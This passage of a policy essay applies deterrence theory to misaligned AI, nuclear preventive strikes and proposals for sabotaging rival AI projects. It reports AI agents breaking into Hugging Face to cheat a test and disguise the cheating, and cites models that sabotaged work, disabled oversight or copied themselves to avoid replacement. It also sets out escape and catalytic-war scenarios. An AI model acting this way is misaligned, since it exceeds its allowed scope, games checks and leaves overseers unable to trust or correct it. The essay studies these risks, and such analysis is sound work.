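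Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues tested a simple version on volunteers in 2020. Players preferred different temperatures and earned more money the closer the result came to their preference. Those who wanted the most cooling pushed the total above the level that was best for the group. When players could also counteract one another, the group lost even more and earnings became very unequal. Losses were greater among several players than between two.

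## Misaligned AI, where no one may have chosen the attack

A threat of retaliation can only deter someone who understands it, has something to lose and controls the act in question. The people who keep a dangerous virus meet these conditions. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. This case is less straightforward because the system could do enormous harm that no person chose but, unlike a virus, might itself understand the threat.

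How well deterrence works depends largely on how the harm comes about. A community might order its AI system to attack, build a system it wrongly believes is safe, or lose control of a system that then acts on its own.

### Attacks that a community orders

When leaders use an AI system as a weapon, the deterrent threat is directed at them, and the deterrence condition applies just as it would if they had fired missiles, because they could lose the same cities in retaliation.

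AI could still make such attacks harder to deter. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, such as pathogens that are slow to cause illness. An attacker could also use AI to spread false information about who was responsible. Either would lower q, the chance of identifying the attacker.

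AI might also allow attacks without the technicians and soldiers they have always needed, who may refuse to take part. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that people who could automate an attack would no longer have to recruit experts who shared their cause. An AI system might refuse too, but a community that trains its own can try to train it to obey.

### Builders who think their system is safe

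A community may cause a disaster while trying to build something useful. Its leaders and engineers can understand a threat of retaliation, but they will weigh it against their confidence in the system and the reward for finishing first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes why some people want that prize. They think whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task, might gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Suppose two rivals each get 3 if neither races to build AGI and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

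Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because it leaves out the danger to the racers. Racers give up some safety for speed, and a system that escaped human control could overpower the winner as well as the loser. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the numbers illustrate how the choice could change. If racing adds an expected loss of more than 1, a community does better to hold back as long as its rival does. If the added loss exceeds 2, it does better to hold back even if its rival races.

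The threat of retaliation can add to that loss, but builders count it only in proportion to how likely they think a disaster is. Let p be their own estimate of the chance that the system will get out of control, and L the harm it would then do to their community. They will hold back when

**B < p × (L + q × r × C)**

Suppose finishing first is worth 100, L and C are both 10,000, and q × r is 0.5. Builders who put p at 1 in 1,000 expect to lose 15, which is less than the 100 they would gain, so they go ahead. If the true chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is 750, and going ahead is a bad mistake. To deter these builders by threats alone, others would have to raise C to more than 180,000, which is probably more than the community has to lose. Evidence that raised their estimate of p to 1 in 100 would deter them without any change in the threat.

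The threat of retaliation is also weakest when the stakes are highest. Builders who succeed may become too powerful for anyone to punish. If the builders fail completely, they and anyone who would have retaliated may already be dead. Retaliation therefore matters mainly for failures that do limited harm. Rivals could instead threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished, which even very confident builders would have to take seriously.

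### A system that acts for itself

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the agents recognized that doing so was outside their assigned task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, but they relied heavily on AI tools to read them and warned that those tools were often unreliable.

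If the investigators are right, nobody at OpenAI chose the attack, and the agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face. If the developer and the victim had belonged to two armed communities, a threat of retaliation might have made the developer's community more careful about its tests. The threat could not have changed the decision to break in, because no one in that community made it.

A more capable system might keep running on computers in many communities after its makers had lost control of it. Bombing its home community might frighten other builders into being more careful, but it would not bring the system back under control and might kill the engineers best able to stop it. Generous and colleagues fear that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force could lose their effect on a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

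Under Nozick's principle, whether others may forbid a community to run such a system depends on whether the harm requires a further wrong decision, and it is unclear whether an AI system's actions involve one. If the system is only a complicated machine, running one that might escape is much like spinning Nozick's roulette wheel. If it makes decisions of its own, its builders are more like a neighbour that is arming, and others would have to wait for the system to do wrong. The wheel seems the better comparison, because a neighbour that is arming can still decide not to attack, and builders who have lost control can't make that decision for the system.

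### Whether an AI system could be deterred

Generous and colleagues say that deterrence requires an adversary to perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They doubt that a powerful AI system outside human control would share the incentives that make deterrence work on people.

Such a system might still have something to lose, even if it did not feel pain or fear death. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid one. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told older models that models with different goals would replace them. In response, some introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable their overseers' controls or tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

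Threatening to shut down a misaligned system may not deter it, because its owners already want to shut it down. Suppose the system expects a 90 percent chance of being shut down if it behaves well and a 95 percent chance if it attacks. Attacking then adds only 5 percentage points to its risk, so the threat gives it little reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore requires a believable promise to leave the system alone if it behaves well, as well as a threat to punish it if it doesn't.

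The agents in the July break-in did respond to the prospect of a penalty. According to METR, they believed that a checker would fail any agent that had cheated. Many looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate instead of giving it up. They were mistaken about the checker, but their reaction suggests that a threat may teach an AI system to hide what it does. Like many human criminals, such a system would lower q in the deterrence condition instead of holding back.

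An AI system is even harder to punish if it has copied itself. Suppose a system has 100 copies in separate places, and its opponents have an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. For ten hidden warheads with the same odds, the chance that at least one survives is only about 40 percent. A surviving copy could also make more copies of itself, which a warhead cannot do.

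Whether those odds make the system impossible to deter depends on what it values. If it needs only one copy to continue its work, losing the other 99 may hardly matter. If its goal requires a great deal of computing power, losing 95 percent of its machines would set it back badly, and its opponents might be able to do that much damage even if they couldn't destroy it. But many of those machines would belong to people in other communities, who might oppose the bombing of their data centres.

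A copy that cared about its own survival would be easier to threaten. The July evidence is discouraging, since some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Other agents had pressed some of them to do this, in one case by arguing that the agent already had no chance of passing. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals are best seen as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. A threat would then have to endanger the goal they share.

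### Legal rights as something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think legal rights could give AI systems a reason to cooperate. They treat humanity and AI as two players in a game. Each can either ignore the other and pursue its own aims, or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack because either would stop it from pursuing its current goals.

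| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think that current law pushes the players towards this outcome. A company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them whenever it likes, and the police and courts would help it do so. An AI system therefore has nothing to gain by obeying the law.

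Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI system could rely on a legal right not to be shut down. Such a right benefits the system only at its owners' expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it when a better replacement became available. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. A system might then provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Both sides would gain from the exchange, and a long series of exchanges could be worth more to each than defeating the other.

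In the table, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 and mutual peace is worth 3,000, so trade has to add more than 2,000 to mutual peace before peace becomes the best response to peace. Attacking remains the best response to an attack, so each player also needs some confidence that the other will choose peace. If trade raised the value of mutual peace to 6,000, a player would choose peace only if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If mutual peace were worth 10,000, a likelihood of 17 percent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show good faith by giving something up.

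An AI system that owned property could face ordinary penalties, such as a fine or a ban on certain kinds of trade. Salib and Goldstein would base fines on how much power an offence helped the system gain, because the first steps towards dangerous power may harm no one. They would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, to improve their own abilities or to keep their activities private. They also suggest an emergency mechanism that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. This would hurt AI systems badly and people much less, so it would be deterrence by punishment aimed at AI systems. A false alarm could trigger it, as with any automatic threat, and it would deter a system less if the system already had all the chips it needed.

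Wealth could also make an AI system strong enough to stop needing peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so rights can hardly make conflict more likely. They add that trade can benefit a system even if it is better than people at every task, because it may prefer to pay a person to do simple jobs and spend its own time on more valuable work. But they accept that the incentive for peace disappears if a system can defeat humanity with almost no losses, or if it is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Rights might then only have postponed a war that humanity could have won earlier.

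No one has tested whether a powerful AI system would keep such a bargain, and independent communities would find it harder to offer one. The model treats humanity as a single player, but a community that honours its contracts cannot promise that 199 others will leave the system alone. Salib and Goldstein rely on courts and police to make the rights believable, but they acknowledge that no higher authority enforces the law between states. Their limits on copying would have the same problem, since one community that allowed unlimited copying could shelter the systems that all the others were trying to restrain.

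### A crisis that no government started

An AI system without weapons might still be able to turn two armed communities against each other. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers a system that can earn or steal enough money to pay for its own computing. Such a system would be far harder to shut down than one confined to its developer's data centre, and a catalytic war would no longer require a human instigator.

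A misaligned AI system could cause a war without intending to and without access to nuclear weapons. Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, imagines two nuclear states whose attempts to regulate AI threaten the computers the system depends on. A crisis between them might be useful to the system. It could pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border, or forge messages between the two governments. It could also pose online as a human expert with an excellent record, then publish invented evidence that one side had moved its warheads.

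Each government would know that it had not started the trouble and would suspect the other. Panda notes that even if a government detected the AI system, fear might lead it to conclude that its adversary was controlling the system. A denial would not help much, since a government that had ordered the attack would also say its AI had acted alone.

The reasoning in the game by Baliga and colleagues shows why a crisis makes this worse. If the evidence is equally likely whether the rival ordered the attack or the system acted for itself, the victim can't use it to tell which happened and has to rely on its earlier suspicions. It might put the chance that its rival was behind such an attack at 40 percent in calm times and 80 percent in a crisis. If it needs to be 75 percent sure before it retaliates, the same evidence would lead it to hold back in calm times and retaliate in a crisis.

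Communities could agree in advance on whether the claim that an AI system acted alone excuses an attack, but either rule has a serious drawback. If they accept the excuse, anyone who orders an attack will use it. If they reject it, builders have a strong reason to be careful, but communities will sometimes destroy one that did nothing worse than lose control of its software. A rogue system could also exploit the second rule to start a war.

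Panda presents all this as a possibility worth studying. He thinks self-supporting systems are probably getting closer, and accepts that people can dispute how plausible each scenario is. Governments will have their own AI systems, which might expose a forgery. A system that depends on data centres and power stations also has good reason to avoid a nuclear war. However, it might aim for a crisis and misjudge how far the crisis would escalate, a mistake that governments practising brinkmanship can also make.

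### Punishing developers before a catastrophe

Developers are much easier to punish than the systems they build, because a company has money to lose, can be located, and has managers who can understand a court order. If small failures come before large ones, governments can make carelessness expensive for developers long before anyone has to consider retaliation. This is the best reason to believe that punishment can still help prevent harm from misaligned AI.

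California tried this after the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

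*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. If California is right, the break-in was partly a case of overconfident builders, because the agents went beyond their task after OpenAI chose to run them despite warnings that they might.

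The suit also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would total only $3.5 million. The court might count violations differently, but the court orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company, like a laboratory that lets a pathogen escape, cannot lose more than it has. Courts can deter companies better by punishing near misses, but that gives companies a reason to hide them. METR worried that its own investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents. A lawsuit that used an investigation's findings against the company could discourage developers further.

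California can sue OpenAI because the company has to answer to the state's courts. A neighbouring community under no higher government would not have to answer to those courts. Fear of retaliation might still lead that community's leaders to control their own developers, much as Waltz expected new nuclear states to guard their warheads. A foreign threat could then influence a laboratory through its own government, but only if that government was willing to slow a project it hoped would win the race.

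## Striking a capability before it is finished

If fear of retaliation won't stop a community from using a catastrophic capability, its neighbours may try to stop it from building one. A weapons programme gives them a reason to attack as soon as they learn of it, but it doesn't protect the community until it has produced at least a few weapons and the community has somewhere to hide them. This may explain why a state's risk of being attacked seems to rise as it gets closer to a bomb and fall once it has one.

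Suppose that a stronger neighbour would lose 100 units in a war with an unarmed community, and 1,000 once that community was armed. If the neighbour thinks war is certain, it should fight now. If it puts the chance of a later war at 5 percent, it expects to lose only 50 by waiting, so it should wait. The expected losses are equal when the chance of a later war is 10 percent, provided that a strike ends the programme for good. If a strike has only an even chance of doing so, this break-even chance rises to 20 percent. It rises to 30 percent if there is also a 5 percent chance that the community already has a hidden weapon and would fire it, adding 1,000 to the neighbour's losses.

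### Waltz and Sagan on preventive war

Waltz thought preventive strikes would be rare because they achieve so little. He distinguished two stages of a nuclear programme. In the first, the country clearly can't make a bomb yet, so an attacker need not fear a nuclear reply. But unless the attack destroys the country's whole potential to build weapons, the country can start again, and the attacker must either keep striking or occupy it. In the second, the country may already have a few warheads. Egypt, for example, could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty. Even if Egypt had been sure the number was zero, it would not have known how many days Israel needed to assemble a bomb from parts.

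Several governments had considered such strikes and held back. The United States could have attacked the first Soviet nuclear facilities, and either superpower could have attacked China's. In 1960 President Nasser warned that Egypt would attack if it was sure Israel was building a bomb. Waltz added that leaders would find it hard to justify destroying a rival for doing what their own countries had done.

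Sagan doubted that military officers would see the matter this way, for five reasons. People who choose a military career, and then spend years in it, tend to think war is likely in the long run, so fighting now looks better to them than fighting later. Their training teaches them to measure victory by the enemy's defeat and to give less weight to the political damage that winning causes. They prefer to attack because an attacker can follow its own plan. They plan one step at a time, and they regard the world after the war as a problem for politicians.

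Sagan's evidence came mostly from the United States. In September 1950 Truman fired the commandant of the Air War College for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press, but other generals continued to favour it in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned that the country would soon have to either consider general war or leave its survival to the whims of "proven barbarians". Admiral Arthur Radford told the National Security Council in November 1954 that the Joint Chiefs could guarantee a good outcome only if war came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

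Eisenhower had no moral objection to preventive war, according to Sagan, but he was appalled by the prospect of governing what was left of the Soviet Union. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954.

The American military also favoured attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. Civilian officials asked Moscow to join in or at least stand aside, and gave up the idea partly because Moscow refused and might have retaliated. In 1969 the Soviet military rehearsed a similar attack, but the Politburo did not approve it, partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. In both cases another nuclear power helped prevent the strike, which is some support for Waltz's belief that additional nuclear powers make an attacker more careful.

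This evidence shows that officers proposed preventive war more often than civilians did, but civilians stopped them in every case. Sagan worried about countries where nobody could stop them. His example was Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in September 1965 to take Kashmir before India had finished building up its army.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Waltz called this the first preventive strike on a nuclear programme, although Iranian jets had slightly damaged the same site in September 1980. He judged the Israeli strike a failure because it made Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it, and won Iraq their support. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, vowed to strike as often as necessary, but Waltz thought the risks would rise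 with each strike.

Later evidence mostly supports him. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, so it may have bought time as well as creating the danger. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991, their target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Defeat in that war and the inspections that followed ended the programme, which is consistent with Waltz's remark about having to control the country.

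Syria offers the best evidence that a preventive strike can work. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. American officials said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, bulldozed the site and put up another building. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations, concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. As far as outsiders know, Syria never tried to build another.

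Syria depended on foreign help and seems to have had one reactor and no second route to a bomb, whereas Iraq had thousands of scientists and engineers. Israel also said nothing about the strike for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Assad had more urgent problems once civil war began in 2011, so nobody can say how much of Syria's later restraint the strike caused.

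Iran had a much larger programme, spread over several sites and partly underground. In June 2025 Israel bombed it for 12 days and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

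The attack also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters, the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the agency had no information on the country's stock of enriched uranium. The most worrying part is the uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts at 441 kilograms.

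Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs after further processing. Without inspections, it is hard to tell how much damage the second campaign added. Iranian officials have refused to send the uranium abroad, and *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, a level suitable for weapons. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and three European powers were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors and accused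 it of "stonewalling".

None of the three countries is known to have built a bomb, which a defender of the strikes can cite, but only Syria seems to have given up after one attack. Waltz was right that an attacker must be prepared to strike again, and he probably underestimated how willing some governments would be to do so. The cases fit Sagan's explanation less well, because elected civilians ordered all of these strikes, and in 1981 the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the cases provide little evidence about what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's laboratories.

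### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposes using the threat of such attacks to restrain the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

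The argument is that rivals would fear a state that alone had superintelligence. That state might invent weapons that gave it control over everyone else, perhaps by disabling their nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system and endanger other states. Rivals could not safely wait until the system was finished, so they would threaten to sabotage the project. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to race ahead.

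The authors expect the threat to work because AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival would start with mild measures and move up a ladder:

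1. Spying on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model while its developers are training it.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, including missile strikes.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other, but most of its steps are deterrence by denial, and only the last is clearly a threat of punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject some comparisons with nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and a builder has reason to fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible, so the attribution problem that weakens deterrence against pathogens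 and cyberattacks matters much less.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two conditions for stability: each side can see enough of the other's work, and each can sabotage it. Governments could improve both. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals should discuss which activities would provoke an attack, agree on ways to check each other's projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that others see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM might also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for rivals to see in.

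Threatening to strike unfinished AI projects deters rivals only if those projects stay vulnerable, which reverses an assumption of nuclear strategy. Missile submarines stabilize a rivalry because nobody can destroy them, but an AI project that nobody could destroy would alarm everyone. Keeping projects vulnerable also has a drawback, because security that a rival government's spies can get past may not stop other thieves, and governments would then have to monitor whoever stole the model.

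### How much sabotage would be enough?

MAIM replaces the chance of identifying an attacker with two other probabilities. Let v be the chance that rivals see a project in time, and m the chance that they then manage to stop it. If B is what the builder would gain by finishing and K is what the project costs, the builder should give up when

**(1 − v × m) × B < K**

Suppose finishing is worth 1,000 and the project costs 50. If v and m are both 0.9, the project still has a 19 percent chance of success, so its expected gain is 190, well above its cost. The project stops being worthwhile only if v × m exceeds 0.95. With nuclear weapons, a very large C can make up for a small chance of retaliation. Here the large quantity is the value of finishing, and the larger it is, the closer to perfect the sabotage has to be.

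Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A state loses its programme whether it stops the project itself or its rivals wreck it, so it might as well try. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that sabotage would probably delay a project instead of ending it, because developers can go back to the last good copy of a model. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, but both kept building at a slower pace.

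Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is useful. They hope MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. Even a determined builder would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a temporary measure, but it means giving up the idea that the threat of sabotage alone could keep the peace permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the effect to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips, and methods for training one model across many sites, will eventually let builders do without huge data centres.

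The danger of war would make the threat more effective. Suppose rivals attack every project they see, and each attack carries a 10 percent chance of a war in which the builder would lose 5,000. With v at 0.9, this adds an expected loss of 450, far more than the project is worth. But the rivals would be in the same war, so the builder may doubt that they will attack. MIRI similarly argues that denial may be too weak for stakes this high, and that punishment strong enough to make up for it could easily get out of control.

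### Seeing the project and drawing the line

MAIM needs rivals to know when a project has become dangerous, and MIRI thinks this is the scheme's main weakness. Hendrycks suggested drawing the red line where thousands of AI systems are doing AI research without human help, since each generation might then quickly build a better one. MIRI objects that a limit so close to superintelligence leaves almost no margin for error. AI is also taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from outside the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that rivals' progress is harder to see than the proposal assumes.

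*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for a gradual trend. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, but they have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

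Vague limits can deter some acts, but these examples concern acts that happen at a particular moment, and a government that crosses the line can see that it has. If a government lets its companies automate a little more of their research each month, it may never think it has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stretch to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also think the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

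The attacks on Iran show how carrying out a threat can make this problem worse. In September 2025, between the two campaigns, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks did great damage, but they also ended the inspections that showed outsiders where the uranium was, which lowered v in the inequality for the next time. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would probably not invite inspectors into the new ones.

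MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Satellites and customs records can reveal chip factories and large data centres far more easily than a model's abilities. But states would also have to give up some harmless and useful AI.

### Hiding places and escalation

Builders could also try to put their projects out of reach, as Iran did when it dug Fordow into a mountain. Delaney considers training in fortified underground centres or across many scattered sites, and replies that computing is now very concentrated and would take time and money to move. For now this reply seems right, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is much harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges. A rival might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or claim to have done so, which could be enough to stop its owners from trusting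 it with weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become harder to hack, partly because AI systems will find and fix the flaws that hackers use. If sabotage and hacking no longer worked, only missiles would be left, and governments would lose the milder options that were supposed to prevent a war. They imagine a government that fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous model there.

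They also warn that a deterrent works only if both sides understand it, and that a leader who has never taken superintelligence seriously may see an attack on a data centre as plain aggression. They add that states might train their AI systems to watch and outmanoeuvre rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power and harder to control.

Hendrycks and Khoja think most of these complaints are about the race itself. They argue that frightened governments with poor information would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, so it is better to agree on steps and signals first. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that stopping it is self-defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or MAIM is more likely to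 lead to nuclear war.

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI, assuming that the United States is ahead and China feels threatened. He puts the chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 percent. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but multiplying them shows that the outcome is unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. The second and third steps are also connected, because the more fiercely China expects the United States to respond, the less likely it is to attack.

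Other researchers would rather make AI less worth attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War to argue for resilience, so that a state could withstand a rival's lead in AI without winning the race or stopping it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A community that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to strike first, so resilience addresses the fear that MAIM takes for granted. But it would help little against a superintelligence that could overcome any defence.

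### Two hundred communities with something to sabotage

MAIM was proposed with a few great powers in mind. If each of 200 communities watched all the others, there would be 39,800 cases of one community watching another. If in each case the watcher had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be about 40 such mistakes a year.

Far fewer communities, perhaps ten, could afford to build superintelligence as long as it requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the rest would have only those ten to worry about. As the cost falls, more could try. Suppose that 20 communities start secret projects and others have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one in time. The chance that at least one project succeeds is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the first success gives its owner control over everyone, it makes no difference that the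 other 19 were stopped.

Preventive attack is even less suited to pathogens. A laboratory that could make a dangerous virus may fit in a basement and look like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for years under the cover of a pharmaceutical enterprise. Bombing such a laboratory might also release the pathogens inside. Preventive attack works best against capabilities that need large, fixed and recognizable sites, which are also the easiest to check under a global restriction.

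Enforcement would have to come from communities with good spies and long-range weapons. They would face the volunteer's dilemma, since each could hope that another would bear the cost and the risk of retaliation. They would be most likely to act against projects that threatened them directly. If a project threatened only its small neighbours, those neighbours might have to deal with it alone.

A small community would have some ways to hinder a large one. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables, which costs very little. A small saboteur would be protected by being hard to trace, although the victim might blame a stronger rival and start a war with it. A small community that controlled a key supplier could also slow a project by refusing to sell. One Dutch company, for example, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

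These methods could delay a large community but would be unlikely to stop it. A great power, by contrast, could destroy a small community's only data centre in an afternoon. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Russia's nuclear weapons make a threat of war believable. A community of fifty thousand people with no AI industry would have the same fear but could not make a comparable threat.

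### A restriction enforced by the strong

Between two equally strong rivals, MAIM is an alternative to a global restriction. Each holds back because the other could wreck its project, so neither needs a higher authority to restrain it. The arrangement limits both in the same way, and each in effect lets the other's spies inspect its work without a formal agreement.

Between unequal communities, the threat of a strike works like a ban. The strong community decides what the weak one may build, checks with its spies and enforces the rule with its missiles, but doesn't have to obey the rule itself. Iran was in the weak position when Israel and the United States, both nuclear powers, attacked it to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. A global restriction would at least bind every community by definition, and an accused community might have somewhere to dispute the intelligence. With 200 communities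 of very different sizes, most relationships would be unequal.

Under Nozick's principle, whether such a strike is legitimate depends on the reason for it. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, gives two reasons to stop a rival's project. One is that the rival might use superintelligence to dominate others, which would require a further decision to do wrong, so Nozick would make the others wait. The other is that the system might escape its makers, which would require no such decision and is closer to his roulette wheel example. A community that relied only on the second reason could justify stopping reckless projects but not careful ones. It would also have to stop its own project if that were equally reckless, which a government afraid of falling behind might refuse to do.

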